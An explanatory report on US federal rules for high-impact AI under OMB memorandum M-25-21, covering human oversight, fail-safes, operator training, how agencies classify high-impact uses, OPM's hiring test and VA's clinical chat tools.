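# Human oversight, fail-safes and operator training for high-impact AI in US federal agencies

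## What the federal rule says and whom it binds

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for work as varied as detecting invasive bullfrogs and estimating which veterans are at risk of suicide. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the 2025 total at about 3,600 disclosed uses, excluding the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Some of these systems shape decisions about individual people. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that carries out the President's policies for how the government runs internally, sets minimum safeguards for those systems. The current safeguards are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum of 3 April 2025 usually called M-25-21. Among other things, agencies must ensure that people can oversee these systems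 and intervene, include a fail-safe where they can, and train and assess the staff who operate them.

OMB presumes that AI used for fraud detection is "high-impact", its label for AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or access to services. An agency that uses software to flag benefit claims as likely fraud must therefore determine who reviews a flag before a payment is stopped, how to halt the software if a corrupted data feed makes it flag thousands of honest claimants overnight, and what clerks need to know about a score in order to disagree with it. These requirements apply unless an official documents that the tool falls outside the definition.

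### The seven minimum practices

Section 4(b) of M-25-21 contains seven practices for every high-impact use case, a use case being one application of AI to one agency task. In short, an agency must:

- (i) test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
- (ii) write an impact assessment, have an independent reviewer check it, and get a signature from whoever accepts the risk;
- (iii) monitor the system in use for harm and loss of performance;
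- (iv) train and assess the people who operate it;
- (v) provide human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe;
- (vi) give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- (vii) let users and the public send in feedback, and use it.

An agency that does not comply must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applies. OMB applies the rules only to the AI function, not to the surrounding information system, so the benefits agency could turn off the fraud score and keep paying claims from the same platform.

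### The exact wording on training, oversight and fail-safes

In practice (iv), OMB requires "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators of AI", so that operators can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. It recommends, using "should" rather than "must", that training recur at intervals "as determined by the agency" and fit the particular system and the way staff use it. An agency could therefore arguably comply by retraining its fraud clerks every quarter or every five years. A general AI course for all staff would be harder to defend.

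OMB does not define "assessment" here. The word most naturally means that agencies must check whether operators can do the job, since it appears alongside training and oversight and all three apply to operators. On that reading, an agency that only collects certificates of attendance has not assessed its operators.

Practice (v) requires agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". "When practicable and ...", they must also equip the AI function with "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". In a footnote, OMB gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent an injury or other harm. OMB concedes that having a person approve each activation would be impracticable, but the agency must still decide how it will oversee the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

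Agencies get to interpret almost every term on which an auditor might fail them. OMB gives no scale for "suitable" and does not say who judges what is "practicable", or on what evidence. Read literally, "consistent with existing agency practices" could let an agency that has never built a fail-safe claim that having none is its existing practice. OMB almost certainly did not mean this, but nothing in the text rules it out.

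Section 5 defines "customer experience" and "open source software" but not "operator", "fail-safe" or "human oversight". The clerk who handles a fraud flag is surely an operator, but each agency will have to decide whether the manager who sets the score's threshold or the contractor's engineer who retrains the model is one too. The memorandum does say that safeguards should be proportionate to the anticipated risk, which at least weighs against using a token reviewer where the harm could be severe.

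### What changed from the 2024 version

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), which the Biden administration issued on 28 March 2024. Much of the language on people and fail-safes is the same in both. The differences in wording are small, but some matter a good deal.

| Point | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Effect |
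|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat training | Agencies "should" repeat it | Agencies "must" provide periodic training | Tighter |
| Automation bias | Training must equip operators to combat it | No mention | Looser |
| Decisions that need a person | Agencies must identify those the AI may not take alone | Oversight must be "suitable" in every high-impact use | Wider but vaguer |
| Fail-safe | Owed when immediate human intervention is impracticable | Owed in any high-impact use, if practicable and in line with existing practice | Wider but easier to escape |
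| Major change to the system | Agencies must update or repeat practices it undermines, training included | No express duty to retrain | Looser |
| Human review of the system in use | At least yearly and after major changes | Periodic, "where feasible" | Looser |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. In 2024, OMB's memo M-24-10 defined the term and made countering it part of the purpose of training. The 2025 memo, M-25-21, removed both provisions. The duty to train staff about automation bias still seems to exist, because nobody can properly interpret an output without knowing when to distrust it. But an auditor working from M-25-21 has to establish that duty before asking to see what clerks learned about automation bias, a step that M-24-10 made unnecessary.

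The list of decisions that the AI may not take alone also helped auditors, because the agency had to write down something others could check. M-25-21 does not require such a list, but it requires oversight for every high-impact use, including those where an agency might earlier have concluded that no decision needed a person.

The fail-safe clause changed most. M-24-10 required a fail-safe when it was not practicable for a person to intervene quickly enough. M-25-21 requires one unless the agency finds the fail-safe itself impracticable. This weakens the duty for systems too fast for any person to stop, where a fail-safe matters most, but extends it to slower systems. The benefits agency's clerks could always have intervened, so M-24-10 arguably never obliged the agency to build a fail-safe. M-25-21 does, since a way to suspend a fraud score is hardly impracticable.

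OMB may not have intended the change. It kept the footnote about automatic safety mechanisms word for word, and that footnote explains why human intervention may be impracticable, but the sentence it is now attached to no longer mentions human intervention. The mismatch looks like a result of hasty shortening. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, count roughly 14,700 words in the older memorandum and 9,700 in the newer one, and find it hard to tell in several places whether OMB cut wording because it was superfluous or because the policy had changed.

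Friedler and Selbst are surer about two deletions outside the practices on oversight and training. Under M-24-10, an agency had to tell people when its use of AI led to a decision against them, and had to let them opt out in favor of a human where practicable. OMB dropped both duties, which they read as a retreat from individual rights. A claimant wrongly flagged for fraud could not have opted out, because OMB had exempted fraud detection from that duty, but would have been entitled to notice. Losing the notice also affects oversight, since people who know that software had a part in a decision are well placed to spot its mistakes. M-24-10 also required some other form of human oversight wherever an agency could not offer an appeal, and M-25-21 does not.

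### Where the rule comes from

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, worked on AI policy in the Biden White House and contributed to M-24-10, so the history she wrote with the law professor Andrew Selbst is partly an insider's account. They trace M-24-10 to 2014, when civil rights groups, researchers and the Obama White House began to examine the potential harms of large-scale data analysis. That work led to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding White House paper published in October 2022. One of its five principles was that people should have human alternatives, human consideration and a fallback when an automated system fails. A year later, President Biden directed OMB in Executive Order 14110 to turn many of the paper's practices into requirements, and OMB issued M-24-10 in response.

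President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and, in Executive Order 14179, gave OMB sixty days to revise the memorandum. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, defended the new policies in a White House release (2025), blaming a widening gap in AI adoption largely on needless bureaucracy and outdated procurement. Given the aim of cutting bureaucracy, Friedler and Selbst are struck by how much survived: the definition of AI, the idea of minimum practices for certain uses, and the rule that an agency must follow those practices or stop using the AI.

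Their explanation is that a government this large needs an "intermediate instrument", a document specific enough for OMB to check and general enough to cover systems for everything from bullfrogs to suicide risk. OMB has one small technical office and could not supervise thousands of systems. It therefore prescribes procedures and leaves their content to the agencies, which largely explains why the duty to provide a fail-safe is one sentence long. Canadian agencies instead fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which determines how much human oversight and training a system needs. Officials there have less room to decide what is "suitable", though an agency can lower its score by adding mitigations.

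OMB's memorandum rests on statutes as well as executive orders. Congress ordered OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI in the AI in Government Act of 2020. It repeated the order in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which also told OMB to draw on the principles in Executive Order 13960 and required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. President Trump signed that executive order in December 2020, and neither administration since has rescinded it. Its principles include that AI should be traceable, regularly monitored and accountable. OMB cites both acts and this order as its authorities, along with Executive Order 14179. A president can have the memorandum rewritten, as happened in 2025, but cannot eliminate the guidance unless Congress changes the law.

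OMB states that M-25-21 governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public. A claimant whose payment was frozen would therefore have to rely on some other law. OMB also made the practices severable, so if a court blocked the fail-safe requirement, the training requirement would stand.

### Who carries it out, and who is exempt

Officials inside the government enforce the rule. OMB can ask an agency at any time for proof that it has implemented the practices. Each agency head appoints a Chief AI Officer (CAIO), who oversees compliance, tracks the high-impact uses and is the only official who may waive a practice. At the large departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, the CAIO must hold a senior executive post and serves as vice-chair of an AI governance board, which is chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official. At other agencies,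 the CAIO must be at least grade 14 on the federal pay scale, down from grade 15 under M-24-10. The decision to accept the risk of a particular system rests with trained officials at what OMB calls the "lowest appropriate level", preferably those accountable for the program's results.

M-25-21 binds nearly the whole executive branch, including independent regulators and the Executive Office of the President, and it covers AI that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, is outside the definition of an agency, as are the Federal Election Commission and laboratories that contractors operate for the government. Basic research is outside the scope as well, and so is an agency's examination of a company's AI for regulatory purposes. The security agencies need more care:

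- Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. OMB encourages them to comply anyway.
- AI that forms part of a national security system is outside the memorandum altogether, whichever agency runs it. Other policies apply there, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons.
- The Defense Department is otherwise bound. Its ordinary administrative systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must meet the minimum practices if they are high-impact.

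The Defense Department, however, does not have to list its individual uses in a public inventory. In 2024 OMB required it to publish at least aggregate figures on the uses it did not list, but M-25-21 does not, so outsiders have little way to judge the department's compliance. An agency can also go further than OMB requires. The Department of Homeland Security applies its own AI directive to its intelligence elements and national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

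### The deadline and the rule's status in December 2026

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the practices. That was sixteen months after OMB's previous deadline of 1 December 2024. After the new deadline, agencies should switch off any high-impact use that does not comply and has neither a waiver nor pilot status.

M-25-21 remains the governing text. OMB's list of memoranda, which ran to late June 2026, still included it and no memorandum that amends or replaces it. The one later AI memorandum on the list, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds requirements for language models and refers agencies to M-25-21 for the rest. The Office of Personnel Management applied M-25-21's high-impact standard to hiring in a memorandum of 27 August, as MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across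 Federal Hiring* reports, and the Department of Homeland Security adopted the M-25-21 definition of high-impact AI in September.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "AI" in new documents. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* notes that agencies need not reissue older texts, so M-25-21 keeps its wording. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) already directs questions to an Office of the Chief Super Intelligence Officer. The order takes its definition from a different statute than the one OMB used in M-25-21, and the White House was due to propose a new statutory definition within sixty days. Until Congress acts on one, an agency that writes "SI" in its own policy should still use OMB's definition to decide which of its systems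 the minimum practices cover.

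## Deciding whether an AI use is high-impact

An agency must follow the seven minimum practices only for high-impact uses, and it decides for itself which uses qualify. If the benefits agency finds that its fraud score is not high-impact, M-25-21 does not require it to train the clerks, check their work or build a way to suspend the score.

An agency classifies each use of an AI product, not the product itself. The same chat program can be high-impact when a nurse uses it to summarize a patient's chart but not when a press officer uses it to shorten a speech. An agency that gives the whole program one label, as the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did with its chat tools, has not classified the individual uses.

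The software must also meet OMB's definition of AI. The definition excludes systems that only follow rules people wrote, such as a script that rejects any form with a blank field. It includes even the simplest model that learns from data.

### The steps in order

OMB's definition of high-impact AI has two parts, and a use must meet both. The decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six interests, such as civil rights, safety or access to services, and the AI output must serve as "a principal basis" for it. Because OMB wrote "a" rather than "the", an output can be one principal basis among several. For example, a fraud score may still be a principal basis for a decision even if a clerk also looked at a bank statement.

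**Check the presumed categories.** Section 6 of M-25-21 lists fifteen kinds of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. They include:

- patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment in health care;
- decisions on eligibility for benefits, and the detection of fraud against government services;
- the identification of criminal suspects;
- screening, hiring, promotion and discipline in federal employment;
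- translation that directly informs an agency decision.

A use outside the list can still be high-impact if it meets the definition. The sensible reading, adopted by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), is that any use in a listed category is presumed high-impact until the agency shows otherwise. OMB's drafting is poor because it introduces the list as covering AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Read literally, this would limit the presumption to systems that had already passed the hardest part of the test.

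Under the principal-basis test, an agency can rebut the presumption that a use is high-impact by showing that the AI output does not supply the justification for the decision. In footnote 27, OMB accepts that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without being a principal basis for the agency's decision.

When an agency concludes that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, an "appropriate agency official" must notify the CAIO in writing. The CAIO must give the document to OMB on request and can overturn the finding at any time. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification. OMB promised detailed instructions for these summaries, but its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which sets the format of the yearly inventory, gives publication instructions only for waivers. M-25-21 does not call for a written finding for uses outside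 the fifteen categories, so auditors may have no record to review.

Agencies organize this work differently. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) describes a working group with a checklist at the Energy Department, an impact assessment form at Labor, and a committee at Transportation that advises the chief AI officer on legal and safety effects. A committee of people outside the program has less reason to avoid a high-impact finding, since the program office would have to do the extra work that follows.

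### Why human oversight does not settle the question

A use can be high-impact even if a person signs off on the system's output, though many officials would assume otherwise. OMB states in section 4(a) that a use can qualify "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action". It adds in section 7 that AI can create risk even when it only informs a decision.

The structure of the rule supports the same conclusion. Human oversight is one of the seven practices, so if having a reviewer were enough to remove a use from the category, an agency could escape the oversight duty by complying with it.

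Footnote 27 and section 4(a) are compatible because section 4(a) concerns whether a person is involved, while footnote 27 concerns what the decision is based on. Suppose two clerks each stop a payment after the fraud score flags a claim. One has compared the claim with the employer's wage records and found a job that the claimant did not report. The other has seen a score of 91 and clicked "confirm". Both decisions had human oversight, but the score was the reason for stopping the payment only in the second.

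### OPM's test for hiring

OPM, which sets federal hiring policy, turned this distinction into a working test on 27 August 2026. Its director, Scott Kupor, set out the test in a memorandum to all agency heads, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). The test is "functional, not formal". An agency must identify what actually supplies the justification for a decision in the documented workflow, and an AI output can be a principal basis "even where a human formally approves the result".

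For an official's review to keep an AI use out of the high-impact category, Kupor expects the official to independently review the supporting data, evaluate the reasoning, and adopt the result as their own. In résumé screening, this means going through the entire application package. The official may read the AI's summary, but must justify the determination from the underlying documents and be able to reach it from those documents alone.

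The counterpart is a rule on ratification. Where officials "in practice ratify AI outputs" without independently reviewing the record, the use is high-impact and the minimum practices apply, whatever the procedure manual says about review. Kupor applies the rule to the most common uses:

| Use of AI in hiring | OPM's usual view | What makes it high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements | Not high-impact | An official adopts the draft without substantive, documented review |
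| Drafting interview questions and rating criteria | Not high-impact | Nobody validates them against the actual duties of the job before use |
| Screening résumés for minimum qualifications | Presumed high-impact, but typically not a principal basis | Officials approve outputs without reviewing the applications |
| Recommending rejections | Same | The official's reason merely restates the AI's |
| Scoring or ranking candidates | Same | Nobody can trace a score to the rating plan and the applicant's answers |
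| Checking the file before a job offer | Not high-impact | The output affects a candidate's rank, rating or eligibility |

The scoring row is the strictest. If an opaque model is the only scoring instrument, a reviewer has no independent record on which to base or justify the decision, so OPM considers the score a likely principal basis "whether or not a human official certifies the result".

The memorandum is guidance. Its assessments are OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, and M-25-21 prevails if the two documents conflict. Each agency remains responsible for its own findings. Kupor also warns that agencies must still meet their other duties after a finding of "not high-impact", such as checking, before deployment and periodically, that AI-assisted steps apply veterans' preference correctly and are accessible to people with disabilities.

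OPM supplies model wording for the finding. The official fills in the use and the tool, states whether the use is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, and describes "the specific facts of the workflow" that keep the output from being a principal basis. In the last clause, the agency commits to revisiting the finding if the tool, criteria or workflow changes materially, or if tests or audits show that the review controls "are not functioning as documented". An agency that needs a waiver must request it in a separate document, because requesting one concedes that the use is high-impact.

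### One résumé screen with two kinds of review

Suppose an agency advertises an IT specialist job that requires a year of specialized experience, and 400 people apply. Software extracts each applicant's experience, compares it with the requirement and recommends rejecting 260 of them, with a short reason for each. A human resources specialist makes the final decision.

The first steps give the same result however the specialist works. The software affects access to employment, and pre-employment screening is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so the agency must treat the use as high-impact unless the principal-basis test shows otherwise.

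In the first version, the specialist reads every application and compares it with the requirement. The software counts eight months of network administration for one applicant. The specialist finds another fourteen months listed under military service on the fourth page of the résumé and marks the applicant qualified. The job takes forty hours, at six minutes an application. The applications and the specialist's judgment justify the results, so the use is not high-impact, provided that an official documents this to the CAIO.

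In the second version, the specialist works from a list of the software's recommendations and approves all 400 in an hour, about nine seconds each. The veteran with 22 months of experience is rejected. The software, job title and signature are the same as before, but the software's output is now a principal basis for the decision, so the agency must follow all seven practices.

An auditor who arrives a year later sees only the file. The differences would be these:

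| Evidence | Independent review | Nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a rejection | The specialist's own, tied to the application and the requirement | The software's, often word for word |
| Access log | Specialist opened the résumé and attachments before deciding | Specialist opened only the list |
| Time per application | Minutes, longer for long applications | Seconds, almost uniform |
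| Disagreements with the software | Some, with reasons | None, or none with reasons |
| Accuracy checks | Results for a sample, weighted toward rejections | None, or only the vendor's figure |

Kupor requires some of this evidence: reasons that trace to specific application material, an independent conclusion in the file for selection decisions, and enough sampling to support the official's reliance on the tool. Kupor does not require the access log or the timings, but an agency would be unwise to omit them. OPM also wants the software's output to identify the documents it relies on. A rationale copied from that output will therefore include page references, and an auditor who checks only for references will pass it along with an independently written one.

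Comparing the software's rationale with the specialist's is the most telling check, but it is possible only if the agency kept both. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, AI output can become a federal record when an agency relies on it in a decision. Some of these records are "intermediary", however, and agencies may destroy those once they have created the next record. An agency could therefore arguably delete the software's rationale as soon as the specialist's is on file. An agency that intends to defend a finding of "not high-impact" should keep both rationales.

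A workflow can also fall between the two versions. If the specialist reads 26 of the 260 proposed rejections, finds them all correct, and approves the rest unread, the sample is decent evidence of the software's accuracy. But the other 234 people were still rejected based on the software's output, and the ratification rule covers their cases.

### Were agencies too cautious?

OPM issued the memorandum because it thought agencies were applying the high-impact category too widely. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, makes the case in a blog post, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Employees who try AI risk being accused of misuse, while the benefits of faster hiring go to someone else, so people "freeze". According to Starr, agencies were assuming that any AI in hiring was high-impact. In a check of minimum qualifications,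 however, the job requirements and the résumé determine the outcome, and software that highlights the relevant lines only supports the check.

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026) that OPM's clear instructions were a positive step but its reasoning was worrying. A tool can strongly affect an outcome and still not be classified as high-impact. Anex-Ries gave the example of applicant evaluation, where software can summarize and assess a candidate and make a recommendation without any of the minimum practices applying. Anex-Ries added that a high-impact label does not ban a tool, which OPM also states in its memorandum.

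Starr doesn't count the overcautious agencies and reports only what OPM heard from talking to them. The public lists suggest that caution varies a great deal. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* contrasts the health department, with two high-impact uses among nearly 450, with VA, where 59% of uses are high-impact. The departments' work doesn't differ enough to explain that gap. An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, also found under-classification at the Small Business Administration. Managers there said that a pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans was not high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* reports. Fraud detection is on OMB's presumed list, and the model could flag individual loans as fraudulent.

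As written, OPM's test meets much of Anex-Ries's objection, because an official who reads every application in full is hard to describe as a rubber stamp. But it is then unclear where the time savings come from. In the example above, independent review took forty hours and nominal review took one. Highlighted lines would speed up full reading somewhat, but most of the remaining savings would come from officials not reading the applications, which is what makes the use high-impact. An agency under pressure to reach 80 days will be tempted to describe the forty-hour process in its finding and run one much closer to the one-hour process.

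If an agency wrongly finds that its reviewers exercise independent judgment, nothing in the minimum practices would catch the error. Once it has made that finding, the agency does not have to test the system before deployment, get an independent review of an impact assessment, monitor the system or assess the reviewers. Those steps would reveal whether the reviewers do exercise independent judgment. The public also gets less information about the use, because OMB's inventory questions about training and fail-safes apply only to deployed uses that the agency itself calls high-impact.

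OPM's safeguards do not ensure that anyone tests whether human review works. Its sampling condition requires an agency to measure the software's accuracy, but not whether officials notice the errors. The revisit clause in its model wording would reopen a finding after a bad audit, but nobody has to carry out the audit. The CAIO can reopen any finding and OMB can ask to see one, if either has a reason to look. A better remedy is for agencies to try out the review on real cases first, attach the results to the finding, and treat the use as high-impact until those results exist. OPM does not require this, but an official who signs a finding without such evidence is vouching for the review when nobody has observed whether it works.

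### VA's chat tools

VA's health system shows the risk of relying on staff's judgment without checking how they use AI tools. VA gives its staff two general chat programs that they may use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA classified neither as high-impact. Its Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) first raised concerns in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short memorandum of 15 January. Clinicians could use the output to support medical decisions and copy it into health records, and the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks.

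VA OIG published its full findings on 11 June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). VA had no way to measure clinical use directly, so the inspectors examined an internal application where staff shared their prompts, the instructions they type into a chat tool. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing, and 6 for other purposes. Staff chose whether to share prompts, so this proportion does not estimate how often they use the tools for patient care, but the prompts show that clinical use was ordinary and that VA could have known about it.

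VA already classified Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note, as high-impact, and applied the minimum practices to it, including pre-deployment testing and training. A clinician who pasted a transcript into Copilot Chat could get a similar draft without those safeguards. According to Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026), VA classifies 215 of its 367 AI uses as high-impact, including the VA.gov chatbot that helps veterans find information. Yet VA did not apply that label to general-purpose software such as Copilot Chat.

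VA leaders told VA OIG inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. VA OIG called the analogy flawed because a search engine links to existing pages, while a chat tool composes new text. Clinicians can judge a search result by its source, but a wrong sentence in a drafted note looks like the rest of the note. VA OIG cites a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, which found that AI-generated clinical notes left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences and that 17% of these omissions were major, meaning they might affect diagnosis or treatment. That is about one major omission for every 170 relevant sentences. The study did not test VA's tools, and VA had no error rates of its own for them.

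The department's public defense was formal. Asked about safeguards in January, its Maryland health system told WMAR-2 News for *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns* (2026) that clinicians use AI only as "a support tool" and that staff always make the decisions. The station then asked whether clinicians had to verify AI text independently before using it, which was the question that mattered under a functional test, but got no answer.

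OPM's test covers only hiring, but its reasoning also applies to clinical uses. A doctor who has just seen a patient and corrects an AI draft of the visit note can justify the treatment from the examination, so the draft is probably not a principal basis for it. But an error the doctor misses becomes part of the record, and a colleague may rely on it months later without knowing that software wrote it. A doctor who asks for a summary of a long chart and prescribes from it without opening the chart can justify the prescription only from the summary. Doctors can use the same chat tool in both ways on the same day, so a single label for the whole tool cannot be right.

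A general chat tool is hard to fit into a system organized by use case, because employees choose the use as they type and nobody can test it beforehand. OMB also lets agencies report common tasks such as drafting documents and summarizing long reports collectively, unless a use is high-impact, and a summary of a patient's chart looks a lot like a report summary. VA leaders said they had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and one cited the instruction to minimize bureaucracy. The inspectors accepted that this view was consistent with M-25-21 but objected that the memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to risk.

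This affected training and oversight. VA OIG found that clinical users got general training, tip sheets and prompt libraries that nobody vetted, not the system-specific training that OMB recommends for high-impact uses. VA did not mark AI-generated text in health records, so nobody could find the notes that an error might have affected. When the inspectors searched the patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, they found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools had caused no harm, because the system had no category for AI, and the patient safety center's AI lead said that staff might file such an event under its effect on the patient.

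VA OIG recommended that the health system define which clinical uses are permissible, evaluate whether to extend the Scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and build AI risks into its patient safety programs. The recommendation on permissible uses addresses the classification problem best, since an agency can classify a finite list of uses. VA agreed to it "in principle" and to the others outright, and set a target of April 2027 for all three, a year after OMB's deadline for the minimum practices. Its plan includes performance assessments before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and training for specific uses. These are most of the requirements for high-impact AI, though VA did not commit to classifying the tools as high-impact. VA OIG lists all three recommendations as open. VA's acting chief AI officer said in September that the department would introduce more general-use tools,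 with both broad and application-specific training, according to MeriTalk's *VA Plans New AI Tools to Cut Administrative Burden*.

The inspectors also had to classify their own AI use. They used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence for the review, and VA OIG explains in an appendix why this was not high-impact. The team used standardized prompts that colleagues had evaluated, checked the output against the source material and took full responsibility for the text. This is a better account than VA gave for its clinicians, because it describes what the reviewers did. However, it relies on the statement that inspection teams do not use AI as "the principal basis" for decisions, while OMB's threshold is "a principal basis", which is easier to meet. The appendix also does not record how often the inspectors' checks changed Copilot's output.

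## Choosing how much a person must decide

An agency must provide oversight "suitable" for a high-impact use, but OMB does not say how much of the decision a person has to make. The benefits agency could have a clerk investigate every fraud flag from the beginning, or it could let the software stop payments and have a clerk check a hundred files a month afterwards. Officials could call either arrangement human oversight, but under the second, a wrongly flagged claimant could lose payments before anyone checked the file.

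### Five forms of oversight

| Form | What the person does | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides with AI advice | Reaches a conclusion from the evidence, with the output as one input | Harm is hard to undo, cases are few, and the person knows things the system does not |
| Person approves each output | Accepts or rejects every recommendation before it takes effect | Harm is serious, cases can wait, and the file holds enough to check the output |
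| Person watches and can intervene | Follows the system's actions and stops or reverses them | Actions come too fast to approve one by one, but harm builds slowly enough to stop |
| Person reviews samples afterwards | Checks some completed actions and corrects errors | Cases are many, and the agency can fully undo a mistake |
| System acts alone within set limits | Sets the limits beforehand and examines the record afterwards | Waiting for a person would itself cause the harm |

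Whether a harm is reversible depends on how quickly the agency reverses it. The benefits agency can repay a suspended benefit in full, but repayment will not restore an apartment the claimant lost in the meantime. A suspension does little lasting damage if clerks correct it within two days, but may do a great deal if it lasts three months. An agency that relies on checking afterwards therefore needs to know how long its corrections take.

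The agency should compare how fast the harm happens with how long a person needs to notice, understand and act. Live monitoring works only if the person can act before the harm happens. If a fault makes the software stop thousands of payments overnight, a supervisor who reads the log at nine in the morning is reviewing afterwards, even if the agency calls the job live monitoring.

The first two forms take staff time on every case, so the workload grows with the number of cases. Sampling takes far less time but corrects far fewer errors. Clerks who check a random 5% of suspensions will find about 5% of the wrong ones, and the rest will stand unless the agency uses what it learns to reopen similar cases.

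Agencies can easily forget to consider what the reviewer knows. Suppose fraud software has already processed a claim and the wage records. A clerk who sees only the same documents can catch a misreading or a misapplied rule, but can't discover a fact missing from them, such as an employer's payroll error, without phoning the employer. Where reviewers have no information that the software lacks, approving every output takes a lot of work and may catch few more errors than reviewing a good sample would. The next section covers experiments on how much reviewers catch in practice.

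The agency need not use the same form of oversight for every output. It could let the software clear claims alone, with clerks sampling the results, and require a person's approval for each suspension. Suspensions would get the stricter check because a wrong one may leave a family unable to pay its rent, while a wrongly cleared claim costs the government money.

In practice, a score meant as advice can easily become one that a clerk merely approves. A clerk who reads the claim and forms a view before looking at the score is making the decision, but one who sees the score first and then searches the claim for support is closer to approving it. The agency can influence this by choosing whether the screen shows the claim or the score first.

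### When nobody can approve in time

OMB's footnote 31 describes the far end of this range, an automatic safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. For example, software might close a gas valve in a federal building when it detects a leak. If the gas could ignite in twenty seconds and an engineer needs ninety seconds to read the alarm, requiring approval would make the mechanism useless.

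People still make decisions about such a system, but they make them before and after it acts. Before deployment, engineers choose what triggers the valve, how often it may close by mistake, and what it must not shut off, such as the heating in a clinic. After deployment, someone examines every activation and is accountable for the result.

Agencies should not apply the valve example widely. The valve closes without human approval because a delay of seconds would cause an injury and because closing it protects people. Stopping a benefit protects the budget but harms the claimant, and the harm from waiting a day for a clerk's decision is usually one improper payment.

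Speed can matter in benefits too, because money paid to an organized fraud ring can rarely be recovered. An agency could let the software hold a payment on its own for two working days, which gives a clerk time to review it. After that, the payment goes out unless a clerk has confirmed the hold.

### What a reviewer needs

Whichever form an agency picks, the person in it can do the job only under certain conditions. M-25-21 does not list them. Five seem essential:

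- authority to reject an output, without a supervisor's signature that an approval would not need and without a penalty for rejecting often;
- enough time for the check, based on how long careful reviewers take with real files;
- access to the source evidence, such as the claim, the wage records and the claimant's letters, as well as the software's summary of them;
- competence in both the program's rules and the kinds of mistake this system makes;
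- a usable way to say no, which takes no more steps than saying yes and actually stops the action.

Strength in one condition does not make up for the lack of another. An expert clerk with full authority but only six seconds per file will approve files without reading them. An auditor can check most of the conditions without judging individual decisions, by asking for the staffing plan, watching a clerk reject a case, and counting the clicks it takes.

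Agencies have sometimes treated the presence of a human reviewer as a sufficient safeguard. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, criticized DHS for classifying some AI uses as not affecting rights on the grounds that a person reviewed the output. It pointed out that people tend to defer to automated outputs, which weakens this safeguard.

### Article 14 and the NIST framework

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

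The Act does not bind US agencies, and these duties are not yet in force in Europe for most public-sector uses. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, listed Article 14 among the provisions that the Commission proposed to postpone. The final amendments took effect in July 2026. They moved the high-risk duties for Annex III uses, which include decisions on public benefits, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

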